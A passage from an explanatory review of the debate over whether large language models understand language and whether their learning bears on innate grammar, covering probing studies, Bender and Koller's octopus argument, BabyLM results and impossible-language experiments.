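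In one test the models chose between two paraphrases, so guessing would be right half the time. The largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, got 23 of the 24 "told" sentences right but only 14 of the 24 "promised" sentences, although the classifier found the correct subject every time. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, answered questions about the "promised" sentences correctly only a quarter of the time, while the classifier scored 90 per cent. Both models apparently tended to answer with the nearest noun even when they contained better information.

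The classifier's scores are somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues report the best result from many layers of each network. A classifier can also pick up information that the model never uses. With one version of Google's Gemma 4, the classifier did barely better than the model's own answers. The models are also small by 2026 standards. Even so, the study gives a reason not to judge what a model represents from its mistakes alone.

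### The octopus

A different argument against understanding has nothing to do with syntax. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. In their definition, meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

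Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A language model trained on text is given only the expressions, so they conclude that it cannot learn the pairs.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other by underwater telegraph cable.

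1. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is extremely good at finding patterns.
2. After listening for a long time, O can predict how B will reply to A. O notices that some words occur in similar places, but could not pick out a coconut if someone showed it one.
3. O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because similar exchanges have happened before.
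4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B got on with it. O cannot build one, not knowing what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and replies with the sort of praise B used to give. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear attacks. A has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has heard nothing similar and cannot help.

Bender and Koller put A's plea to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

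Their other example is a computer trained on a huge number of Java programs, but not on what they do when run. They argue that such a system could not learn to carry out a program, because nothing in its training connects the code to its effects.

The story contains a point about meaning and a prediction that a system trained only on form will reveal its lack of understanding when something new comes up. The prediction has not held for the bear, since today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the internet contains a great deal about bears and sticks, while O overheard only two people. But then O failed because it had too little text, and the prediction applies only to situations unlike anything people have written about. The point about meaning remains, since good advice about bears does not show that a chatbot could recognise one.

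*Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023) makes that point more sharply. Its title refers to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. We can understand words for things we have never encountered, such as "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks, because we know what horses, horns and vanishing are. But the chain of definitions must eventually reach words that we learned through the senses. Mary could see shades of grey, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, could still touch things, but ChatGPT had only words defined by other words.

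How much of this applies to a current model depends on its training. Gemma 4 learned from other media as well as text, so it did not learn from form alone. Training a model to write programs that must pass tests also supplies the connection missing from the Java example, because the reward depends on what the code does. Neither kind of training gives a model the experience of being chased by a bear, but both give it information that O lacked.

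Bender has not softened her view since 2021, when she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". She defined a stochastic parrot as a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning" (reprinted in the Language Hat post *linguist vs chatbots*). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the term "artificial intelligence" does not name any coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since 1956. She also wrote that claims of "natural language understanding" lack support because researchers take very large datasets or a variety of tasks as proof of general ability.

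She also argued that protein folding, chess, translation and answering questions can look like the work of one flexible learner even though "these are all separate systems". That is true of a protein predictor and a chess program, but much less true of language tasks. Beguš and colleagues used a single model, o1, for ambiguity, movement and sound rules, and it could also translate and write programs.

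### Meaning among words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller in 2022. They rely on the philosophical theory of conceptual roles, in which a word's meaning depends largely on how it relates to other words and ideas in someone's mind. To know what "widow" means is to know that a widow has been married, that her spouse has died and that she may marry again. Someone can know all this without having met one. If such relations leave traces in text, a language model can learn them.

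Piantadosi compares text to a shadow of thought. Mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes recover the full shape of a moving system from a flattened record of its movements over time. He suggests that a good enough learner could similarly recover part of how people think from what they write. He also cites evidence that, in simple domains, a few labelled examples are enough to match a model's internal arrangement of words to the world. For example, a system that has learned from text how the four compass directions relate could find south and west after someone points out only north and east.

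If O is like this, it might identify the objects on the islands surprisingly quickly once someone had shown it a few. That would mean it had already learned a good deal from the cable. Bender and Koller could say that O still knew no meanings until someone showed it the objects. The disagreement is then partly about the word "meaning". Both sides can accept that O has learned how words relate to one another but not how they relate to things, and they disagree about which of these should be called meaning.

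Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that predicting text well requires understanding it. He makes the argument in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk. A table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and". But if the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, Hinton says, predicting that word really well requires understanding the question. He concludes that training a network to predict as well as possible forces it to understand.

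Multiplication shows the strength of this argument. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so only a system that has learned how to multiply could predict every product. But real networks do not predict perfectly, and a shortcut may be enough to get most predictions right. In "John told Mary to leave", for example, a network could work out who is to leave by picking the nearest noun before the verb. Sentences like this are far more common than ones like "John promised Mary to leave", so a network that relied on the rule would do almost as well in training and still get the second sentence wrong. Hinton's argument is good evidence that prediction pushes a network towards understanding, but "forces" is too strong, and how far prediction pushes it has to be tested subject by subject.

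Hinton also told Mounk that people who talk of stochastic parrots are typically linguists influenced by Chomsky. This is a poor description of Bender, who coined the phrase. Marcus reports in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that she attacked the 2023 essay for dwelling too much on grammaticality and innateness.

### Three senses of "understand"

People in this dispute use "understand" in at least three ways. It can mean responding correctly, having an internal model of the subject, or doing what humans do the way they do it.

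| | Responds correctly | Has an internal model of the subject | Works as humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 essay | Expects characteristic errors | Denies | Denies |
| Chomsky in his May 2023 interviews | Expects steady improvement | Denies knowledge of language in his technical sense | Denies |
| Bender and Koller | Grants for familiar exchanges, denies for new ones | Denies for systems trained only on form | Denies |
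| Piantadosi | Affirms | Affirms, at least for relations among words | Treats as a hypothesis to test |
| Hinton | Affirms | Affirms | Leaves open |

Hinton called the likeness between a brain's learning and a language model's "a huge open question" (last column). A person has about 100 trillion connections between neurons and lives for about two billion seconds, while the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. He thinks the brain may therefore use a different learning procedure, although he believes the two are similar at a very abstract level.

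A single case can also meet some of the three senses and not others. The MetaFilter user who tested the "too stubborn" sentence imagined aliens who talk by placing tokens on a grid, under a grammar that happens to match the rules of the board game Go. If they met the Go champion Lee Sedol, they would take his moves for conversation. They would rightly conclude that he was intelligent, but they would be wrong to think he understood them. He would respond correctly and have an excellent internal model of Go, but no model of what the aliens were talking about.

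One of Aaronson's readers objected more broadly that ChatGPT only seems to interpret sentences and to learn. Aaronson answered that in that case programmers were adopting models that only seem to write working code. His reply works for anything judged by its results, since code that runs is working code no matter how it was produced. It does not help a linguist who wants to know how a child comes to understand a sentence.

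## Whether language models refute innate grammar

Chatbots write grammatical English although nobody programmed a grammar into them. Piantadosi argues that the models behind them are genuine theories of language and that their success undermines strong claims about how much of grammar is innate.

A theory of grammar should specify how words combine and predict which combinations speakers will accept. A trained network does both, using billions of numbers in place of written rules. Piantadosi connects such networks with an older tradition in linguistics, which holds that grammaticality comes in degrees and that speakers remember many ready-made constructions. He adds that the networks learned grammar without any of the methods some linguists had thought essential to a science of language.

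His case against innateness is that if a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire one from text, a built-in grammar isn't necessary. This is a good answer to some linguists, who thought that statistical learning could never discover grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 review which held that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in grammatical structure. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about children, who hear a limited amount of speech, so an LLM trained on much of the internet does not test it.

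### Likely sentences and grammatical ones

Katzir's *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* rejects the claim that such models are serious theories of the human mind, let alone better ones than those of generative linguistics. One of his objections is that they don't distinguish how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical. A speaker can find a sentence very improbable and still know that it is grammatical, while a language model only assigns it a probability.

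His other objection concerns the distinction between knowing a language (competence) and using it (performance). People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are on the table", but they recognise the mistake when someone points it out. Katzir and the linguist Danny Fox argued in 2024 that a network has the error-prone behaviour but no error-free knowledge behind it.

Minimal pairs are the usual way to separate grammar from everything else that affects probability. Futrell and Mahowald describe a test of GPT-2 that combines two subjects with two verbs:

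| | is | are |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | correct | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinet | wrong | correct |

The two verbs in each row share the same context, so the topic of the sentence cannot explain the difference in their probabilities. GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time after a plural subject and 79 per cent of the time after a singular one. People asked to produce the verb in such sentences get it right 85 per cent of the time.

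Comparing the two subjects in one column keeps the verb the same, so it doesn't matter that one verb is more common than the other. The singular subject made "is" more probable in every case, and the plural subject made "are" more probable in 95 per cent of cases. So even when GPT-2 wrongly gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after a singular subject, it still gave "is" a higher probability than it did after a plural one. A tester who looked only at which verb was more probable would have missed this.

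Futrell and Mahowald think a network can have knowledge it fails to use. For example, in the small models that Lu and colleagues tested, a classifier could often find the correct subject inside a model that gave the wrong answer. This is a gap between knowledge and use, but the classifier also made mistakes, so the knowledge it found falls short of the error-free competence Katzir has in mind.

The networks are given a good and a bad version of each sentence to compare, which is also an easier test than the one speakers pass every day. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, mention the objection that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good version beside it.

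### How many words a child hears

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the reply to Piantadosi by Kodner, Payne and Heinz, puts most weight on data. Children hear at most about 10 million words a year. Around the age of three, most of them have a vocabulary of under 1,000 words and already follow most of the grammar of their language. Language models have needed far more:

| Learner | Words or word pieces |
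|---|---|
| Child by the age of three | up to about 30 million |
| Child by the age of five | 6 to 60 million |
| BERT, a Google language model | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020 | 300 billion |
| Many current LLMs | trillions |

The last figure comes from Wilcox (2025). At 10 million words a year, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on, and another 100,000 years for each additional trillion. The psychologist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins 2026), says that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. He says that training GPT-2 on the same amount produces "a nonsense generator".

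Innate grammar is only one possible reason for the gap. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland attributes the gap to the way children learn. They handle objects, crawl towards toys and point at whatever interests them, while a language model is trained on a fixed set of text. However, Yang and colleagues note that blind children also learn to talk, so sight, at least, is not essential.

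Kodner and his co-authors also deny Piantadosi's premise that the networks are "relatively unconstrained", because a learner that considered every possible pattern would need impossible amounts of data and computing time. Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner can learn any computable language from examples. But that learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out, and its examples must come from a well-behaved source.

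Real networks favour some patterns over others. In one experiment cited in the reply, researchers trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted two rules, one based on nesting and one on order. Transformers learned the nesting rule, while some of the other networks learned the order rule. The training data were the same, so the difference must have come from the networks.

The reply suggests that if small models ever succeed, their built-in biases will be "some form of the Universal Grammar". This stretches Chomsky's term to cover biases that are not specific to language, since engineers also use transformers for images and protein sequences. If such general biases were enough for a child to learn a language, Chomsky would be wrong about what is innate.

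The reply also compares LLMs to aeroplanes, which reveal little about how birds fly. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because aeroplanes did show that flying does not require flapping wings. A network could similarly show that learning a grammar does not require an innate one. For that result to apply to children, the network would have to learn from about as many words as a child hears.

### The BabyLM challenge

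Piantadosi expected training on very small datasets to "inevitably improve". Kodner and his co-authors doubted it. They pointed out that language engineers had always made progress by using more data, and thought only a paradigm shift would change that.

Since 2023, researchers have competed every year in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model on a limited number of words. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million, roughly what a person might encounter in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs and covers 12 areas of English grammar.

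Bazin and colleagues compared the best models from the first three rounds. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest. It learned to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, and it chose the correct sentence 81 per cent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and 20 adults pooling their answers scored 96 per cent. Adults are a reasonable standard because several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

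Piantadosi was right that small models would improve, but most of the improvement came early. Among models trained on 10 million words, one from 2021 scored 73 per cent, the 2023 winner 80 per cent and GPT-BERT 81 per cent. The winners of the 2025 round did no better on this test.

These scores also flatter the models in several ways.

- **Text:** Only about 19 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and 10 per cent was speech to children. A third of it came from a collection that another language model had written, and that model had learned from far more than 100 million words.
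- **Repetition:** Most of the models read their text between three and ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice.
- **Hindsight:** A model that fills in blanks can use the words after the gap, which a listener has not heard yet. A GPT-2 model that only predicted the next word scored 75 per cent after 100 million words.
- **Loose pairs:** Futrell and Mahowald report that a simple n-gram model does surprisingly well on BLiMP, because many of its pairs also differ in how common their word sequences are.

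Another BabyLM test measures whether a model tends to learn grammatical or superficial rules. Researchers train the model on sentences that fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a superficial one, such as "'the' comes before 'a'", then test it on sentences where the two rules disagree. The 2023 winner among models trained on 100 million words leaned slightly towards grammatical rules. Most other entries, including the winner on 10 million words, leaned towards superficial ones. Crain and Nakayama found no sign that the children they tested on questions preferred superficial rules.

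### Four classic problems

BLiMP mostly tests constructions that children hear all the time. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on rarer ones, and Yang and colleagues built a test around four of them, with 4,500 minimal pairs in all:

| Problem | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
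| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a part of a sentence, such as "after seeing Jack", that a question word cannot move out of. Binding determines whom words like "herself" can refer to. The "wanna" problem concerns when "want to" can contract to "wanna". It cannot do so in the grammatical question "Who do you want to laugh?", because "who" belongs between "want" and "to".

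The researchers trained transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them from transcribed speech and most of the rest from simple written English. They removed every sentence that directly showed the right answer to one of the four problems, such as a question with an auxiliary inside its subject, so the models had to rely on indirect evidence. A larger set of 100 million words kept those sentences. For comparison, the researchers also trained 5-gram models and tested the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

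These are the percentages of pairs each model got right, where guessing would score 50:

| Problem | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | 5-gram, 10M | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 43.6 |

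The transformer did better than chance on all four problems after training on only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues think this challenges the assumption that the input is too poor to learn from without innate constraints.

The 5-gram scores weaken that conclusion. A 5-gram model cannot represent phrases, yet it did better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna". So the transformer's scores on these two problems at 10 million words are no evidence that it had found the structure behind them. The results on islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformer improved with more text while the 5-gram model stayed near 60 per cent on islands and below 50 per cent on binding.

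On question formation, the textbook case, the transformer got slightly worse as its training data increased. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored over 90 per cent on every part of the test, so the problem can be learned from enough text. But nothing in the table suggests that 50 million words are enough for a transformer of this type.

Other small models have failed on similar problems. The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech to children did not learn the phrase-based rule for questions either. Networks trained on the same 9.6 million words did barely better than chance on questions such as "Which letters did you burn without reading?", in which "letters" is the object of both verbs. The training task may partly explain these failures. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe networks that were trained to turn statements into questions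 and learned the wrong, order-based rule. A more realistic training task on the same data led to the right rule. Most such successes have used artificial data, though, which makes them a weak guide to what children could do.

Yang and colleagues compared their models with children from earlier studies:

| Problem | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
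| Islands like "after seeing Jack" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands inside complex noun phrases | 55% (age 3–4) | 92.5% (age 4–5) |
| Binding | 57.5% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their scores can't be compared directly with a model's. For instance, a child who forms 38 per cent of questions correctly is not doing worse than chance. The rate of improvement is more informative. On binding, children gain about 32 points in two years, while hearing perhaps 20 million words, whereas the transformer gained 20 points from an extra 90 million words.

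### Missing sentences and added biases

Linguists have argued for decades about how often children hear the sentences that would settle each problem. Yang and colleagues put such sentences back into the training text at their natural rate, about 0.2 per cent for questions and 0.07 per cent for binding, and found no consistent benefit. For islands and binding, this suggests that networks can learn much from related constructions. The result for questions is less informative, because a model that scores 55 per cent has not learned the rule with or without those sentences.

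They also tried giving the transformer some help of the kind a child might be born with. All these experiments used 10 million words:

1. Before seeing any English, some models practised on strings of nested brackets, which might prepare them for phrases inside phrases.
2. Other models received the grammatical structure of each training sentence from a separate program, and training encouraged them to connect words that were close in the tree.
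3. A third group could at first use only nearby words, and their memory lengthened during training. Some psychologists think that a young child's short memory makes grammar easier to learn.

The models that learned from trees did best on general tests such as BLiMP. Among the four classic problems, they improved on questions and binding but not on islands, where combining brackets with a short memory helped. No bias brought the models close to a child's efficiency on all four.

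This result is awkward for both camps. The plain transformer learned too slowly to show that children need no innate grammar, but a transformer with some grammar built in did not learn much faster. Followers of Chomsky may be right that these were the wrong biases, but their explanation of children's speed would still depend on a bias that nobody has shown to work.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM and related work do not justify claims to have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They also conclude that the models' failures do not show that grammar is unlearnable without innate help. Their argument that networks and children work differently is less convincing. It rests partly on two GPT-2 models that scored the same on BLiMP, one trained on 4.3 million words from recordings of conversations with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They expected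 a model of a child to benefit from a child's input. But, as they acknowledge, the two texts may contain equally good evidence about grammar, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on child-like text gave better results than training on Wikipedia on three of the four problems.

### A thousand days of sound

All these models start with written words, whereas a child hears sound in a particular order and has to find the words in it. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) made it possible to study learning under those conditions by recording 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days.

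In *The Richness of Experience* (2026), a Princeton team led by Uri Hasson trained separate models for eight of these children, each using only what that child had heard. According to a Russian news report, *Neural Network Trained on Recordings of a Thousand Days of Infants' Language Environment* (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, 2026), one part of the model cut the stream of speech into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece from those before it. The model went through the days in their original order and repeated each day's material at the end of that day, to imitate the way sleep strengthens memory.

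The models began with no knowledge of language. They took about one simulated year to learn to recognise the sounds of English, then built a vocabulary of several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. Models that skipped the nightly repetition also learned far fewer words, even when they received plenty of speech during the day.

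Of all the experiments with small models, this one comes closest to a child's experience, and it strengthens the case that children can learn sounds and words without innate knowledge of language. It did not test grammar, which is the centre of Chomsky's argument. The nightly repetition also gives some support to the BabyLM organisers, who let models reread their text on the grounds that people can return to what they remember. Bazin and colleagues had objected that the organisers gave no justification for this. However, repeating one day's speech is very different from reading a whole childhood's worth of text ten times.

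### The middle position and its critics

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models test linguistic theory's claims about what a learner needs but do not replace the theory. They think linguists have the best available description of what speakers know, and they use it in their own experiments. Tests like the four problems above exist only because generative linguists discovered islands and binding.

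Futrell and Mahowald's article, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted together with 25 commentaries, opens with a formal linguist called Norm having lunch with an engineer called Claudette. Two commentators, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, thought its moderate tone was a disguise and wrote that "Norm is on the menu". Futrell and Mahowald deny this in their April 2026 reply, but they are not neutral. They write that a researcher who built neural networks in the 1980s could look at today's models and say "see, I knew it could work!", while a generative linguist could not. They add that if networks turned out to have learned the structures that generative linguists describe, it would be a striking victory for generative grammar.

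Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, while human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this conclusion wouldn't follow even if the whole description were true. Children also hear a stream of sound that isn't marked with its grammatical structure. A system that learns from strings can form an internal hierarchy, and researchers have found evidence of one by altering a network's internal numbers and observing how its output changes. This evidence refutes the claim that networks cannot represent structure, but it doesn't establish that they have the same structures as people, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that networks sometimes group words wrongly.

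Elliot Murphy and colleagues argued from the models' mistakes. In one test, they asked a chatbot to imagine that "glart" is both the name of some alien creatures and a word for the act of pleasing, then to decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, admit that they were unsure themselves. They tried the test on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the intended answer and pointed out that the answer depends on whether "glart" takes its subject and object in the same order as "please". They also doubt that knowing a grammar requires passing such a test, since many people would fail it.

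Other commentators accepted that the models' abilities are real but doubted that they reveal anything about the human mind. Philip Resnik observed that sharks find their prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so success at the same task need not mean the same mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark whose brain was easy to examine. They would, but they would mainly learn that there is another way to find prey.

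Futrell and Mahowald's reply is more cautious about innateness than Piantadosi. It states that language models count against the view that innate biases must be strict and specific to language, but not against innate biases as such. (Bazin and colleagues list Futrell and Mahowald among those who think the models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which does not fit this statement.) Bayes' theorem makes the difference between strict and soft biases precise. Evidence multiplies a grammar's prior probability, so it can overcome a soft bias, which makes that probability low, but not a strict one, which makes it zero.

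A strict constraint gives a forbidden grammar G a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, whereas a soft bias gives G a low but nonzero probability, which evidence can raise. If a child starts out favouring another grammar by 1,000 to 1, and each sentence the child hears is twice as probable under G, ten sentences make the two grammars about equally likely, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

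Chomsky's switches are strict limits that allow a fixed set of grammars and exclude the rest, while the biases of large networks are mostly soft preferences. Rawski and Heinz objected that every learner has strict limits, since none can consider a pattern that no computer could compute. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but regard it as trivial. They write that theorists were surprised by how much depends, in large networks, on the soft preferences within those limits. No one has yet shown that soft preferences are enough for a child to learn a language.

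### Possible learners and actual children

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "explanation". A how-possibly explanation shows a way something could happen, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that actually produces it.

Their example of the first type is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved any token with too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the threshold was only about a third of a token's neighbours, the two kinds ended up in separate districts. The model undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination, though it doesn't explain how any real city became segregated.

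Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can do the same for claims about what a learner must have. In their view, Kodner and his co-authors wrongly dismiss the models because they are not how-actually explanations, while Piantadosi mistakes a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one. A how-actually explanation would also require the model to take in the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly, and go through internal steps that correspond to those in the brain at some suitable level of detail. Current LLMs do not meet these conditions.

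This is a sensible way to divide the question, but a how-possibly explanation applies only to the conditions in which someone has tested it. An LLM shows that a learner without innate grammar can acquire grammar from trillions of words. Showing the same for tens of millions of words requires a model that succeeds with that many. Hasson's models come close for vocabulary, but no model in these experiments comes close for forming questions.

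### What would settle the matter

The clearest evidence against the need for innate grammar would be a model that has none and learns to make the full range of judgments a child makes, from the data a child gets. It should learn from no more than about 50 million words, mostly speech, with no text from larger models. The same model should handle questions, islands, binding and other grammatical phenomena, and it should be able to judge a single sentence without comparing it to an alternative. It should also do this in many languages, since most of the evidence so far comes from English.

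Such a model would show that the last step of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is wrong, because general biases would be enough, though children might still use something more specific. If the model also made children's mistakes, at about the ages when children make them, it would be a serious candidate for how they actually learn.

Failures are harder to interpret, because another design may succeed however many networks fall short. Futrell and Mahowald warn against assuming that the models of 2026 are as good as such models will get. To make a case for innate grammar, someone would therefore have to build a specific proposal about universal grammar into a model and show that it learns at a child's pace, while models with equally strong but general biases do not. Yang and colleagues' experiment with grammatical trees was a small step in this direction, but the trees came from a program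 that already encoded English grammar, which is more help than a child would have under any theory of universal grammar.

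## Whether language models can learn impossible languages

In the 2023 essay, Chomsky and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", and that a universal grammar limits the languages people can learn. Researchers test the first claim by training one network on ordinary text and an identical network on text altered by a rule that no human language uses. If the claim is right, both networks should learn equally well.

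Human languages have many rules that refer to phrases and, as far as linguists know, none that work by counting words. Followers of Chomsky attribute this to the limits of human learners. A model that learned languages with word-counting rules just as well as human ones could write perfect English and still not help explain why nobody speaks such languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, quote an email in which Chomsky compares such a model to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", which allows every law of nature and everything impossible as well. But if a network with no built-in grammar had trouble learning impossible languages, general biases might explain why those languages don't exist.

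The essay's only experimental support was a link to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on unnatural text such as partly reversed sentences, and the networks still learned to match verbs with their subjects. This was evidence about neural networks, but not about the transformers behind ChatGPT. The two researchers discuss the 2020 paper in a later commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025).

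### People taught impossible rules

The best-known human evidence comes from a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003). Musso, Moro and colleagues taught native German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese. They also taught invented rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the principles of universal grammar, for example by counting words to decide where a negation goes. For both languages, activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe important for language, increased as participants learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones.

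Futrell and Mahowald point out, however, that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. The experiment therefore suggests that the brain processes real and impossible rules differently, not that people cannot learn the impossible ones. A follower of Chomsky can reply that the participants solved the impossible rules like a puzzle, using abilities other than the language faculty. That would explain the scans, but it would also mean that learning a rule does not by itself show whether the rule could belong to a human language.

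The scans also have limits, because more activity in Broca's area as a whole could come from parts that respond specifically to language or from parts that respond to many kinds of task. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) found both kinds there. When the imaging study appeared, a press release from its publisher, Nature Neuroscience, mentioned a commentary by the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, who wanted several issues settled before anyone called Broca's area the seat of universal grammar.

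The participants were also adults who already had a language, whereas Chomsky's claim is about children. Researchers can't test that claim directly because exposing children only to impossible languages would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*. The belief that children could not acquire such a language rests mainly on the fact that no community speaks one. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) describe a less stringent version of Chomsky's view, in which people have strong biases against such languages but no absolute bar. The imaging experiment is easier to reconcile with that version.

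### English shuffled, reversed and counted

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on a transformer. They made twelve altered versions of the English text from the BabyLM challenge and trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on each one five times, from different random starting points.

The table shows what some of the alterations do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the pieces "books", "he" and "lf", and most of the alterations move these pieces separately.

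| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle, new for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle for all sentences of one length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Fixed shuffle within each group of three pieces | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other piece first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
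| Reversal after a random point, marked R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Reversal of the whole sentence | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending (S) four pieces after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Verb ending (S) four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Adding a marker by itself makes a text slightly harder to predict. Kallini and colleagues therefore compared the reversed versions with English that had the R marker but no reversal, and the counting versions with English in which the S marker came right after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf").

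They mainly measured the model's perplexity on 10,000 sentences that were not in its training data. Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. But the reversed versions came much closer to their comparison text, and the differences for the counting rules were "quite minimal".

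A counting rule affects only the marker, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the marker's surprisal, which is high when the model gives the marker a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(marker | everything before it)

A marker with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Surprisal was lowest for the model whose marker came straight after the verb. The other two models also learned to predict the marker's position, though less well. GPT-2 counted pieces more easily than words. This clearly differs from people, who are unlikely to treat "lf" as a unit of English.

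In a third experiment they looked inside the networks. They gave a network the start of a sentence with a singular subject, then replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the network now predicted the plural marker, the new numbers must have carried the information that the subject was plural. In all three networks, information about whether the subject was singular or plural was at the subject in the early layers and then moved to the last position before the marker. The network trained on the near-English version reached this solution sooner, after about 1,500 steps.

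Kallini and colleagues attribute the models' preference for English to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Training a network to predict the next word biases it towards using nearby words, and shuffling moves the helpful words further apart. Nobody programmed this bias in as a rule of grammar, and people may share it because they also take in language one word at a time.

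### Text with no order to learn

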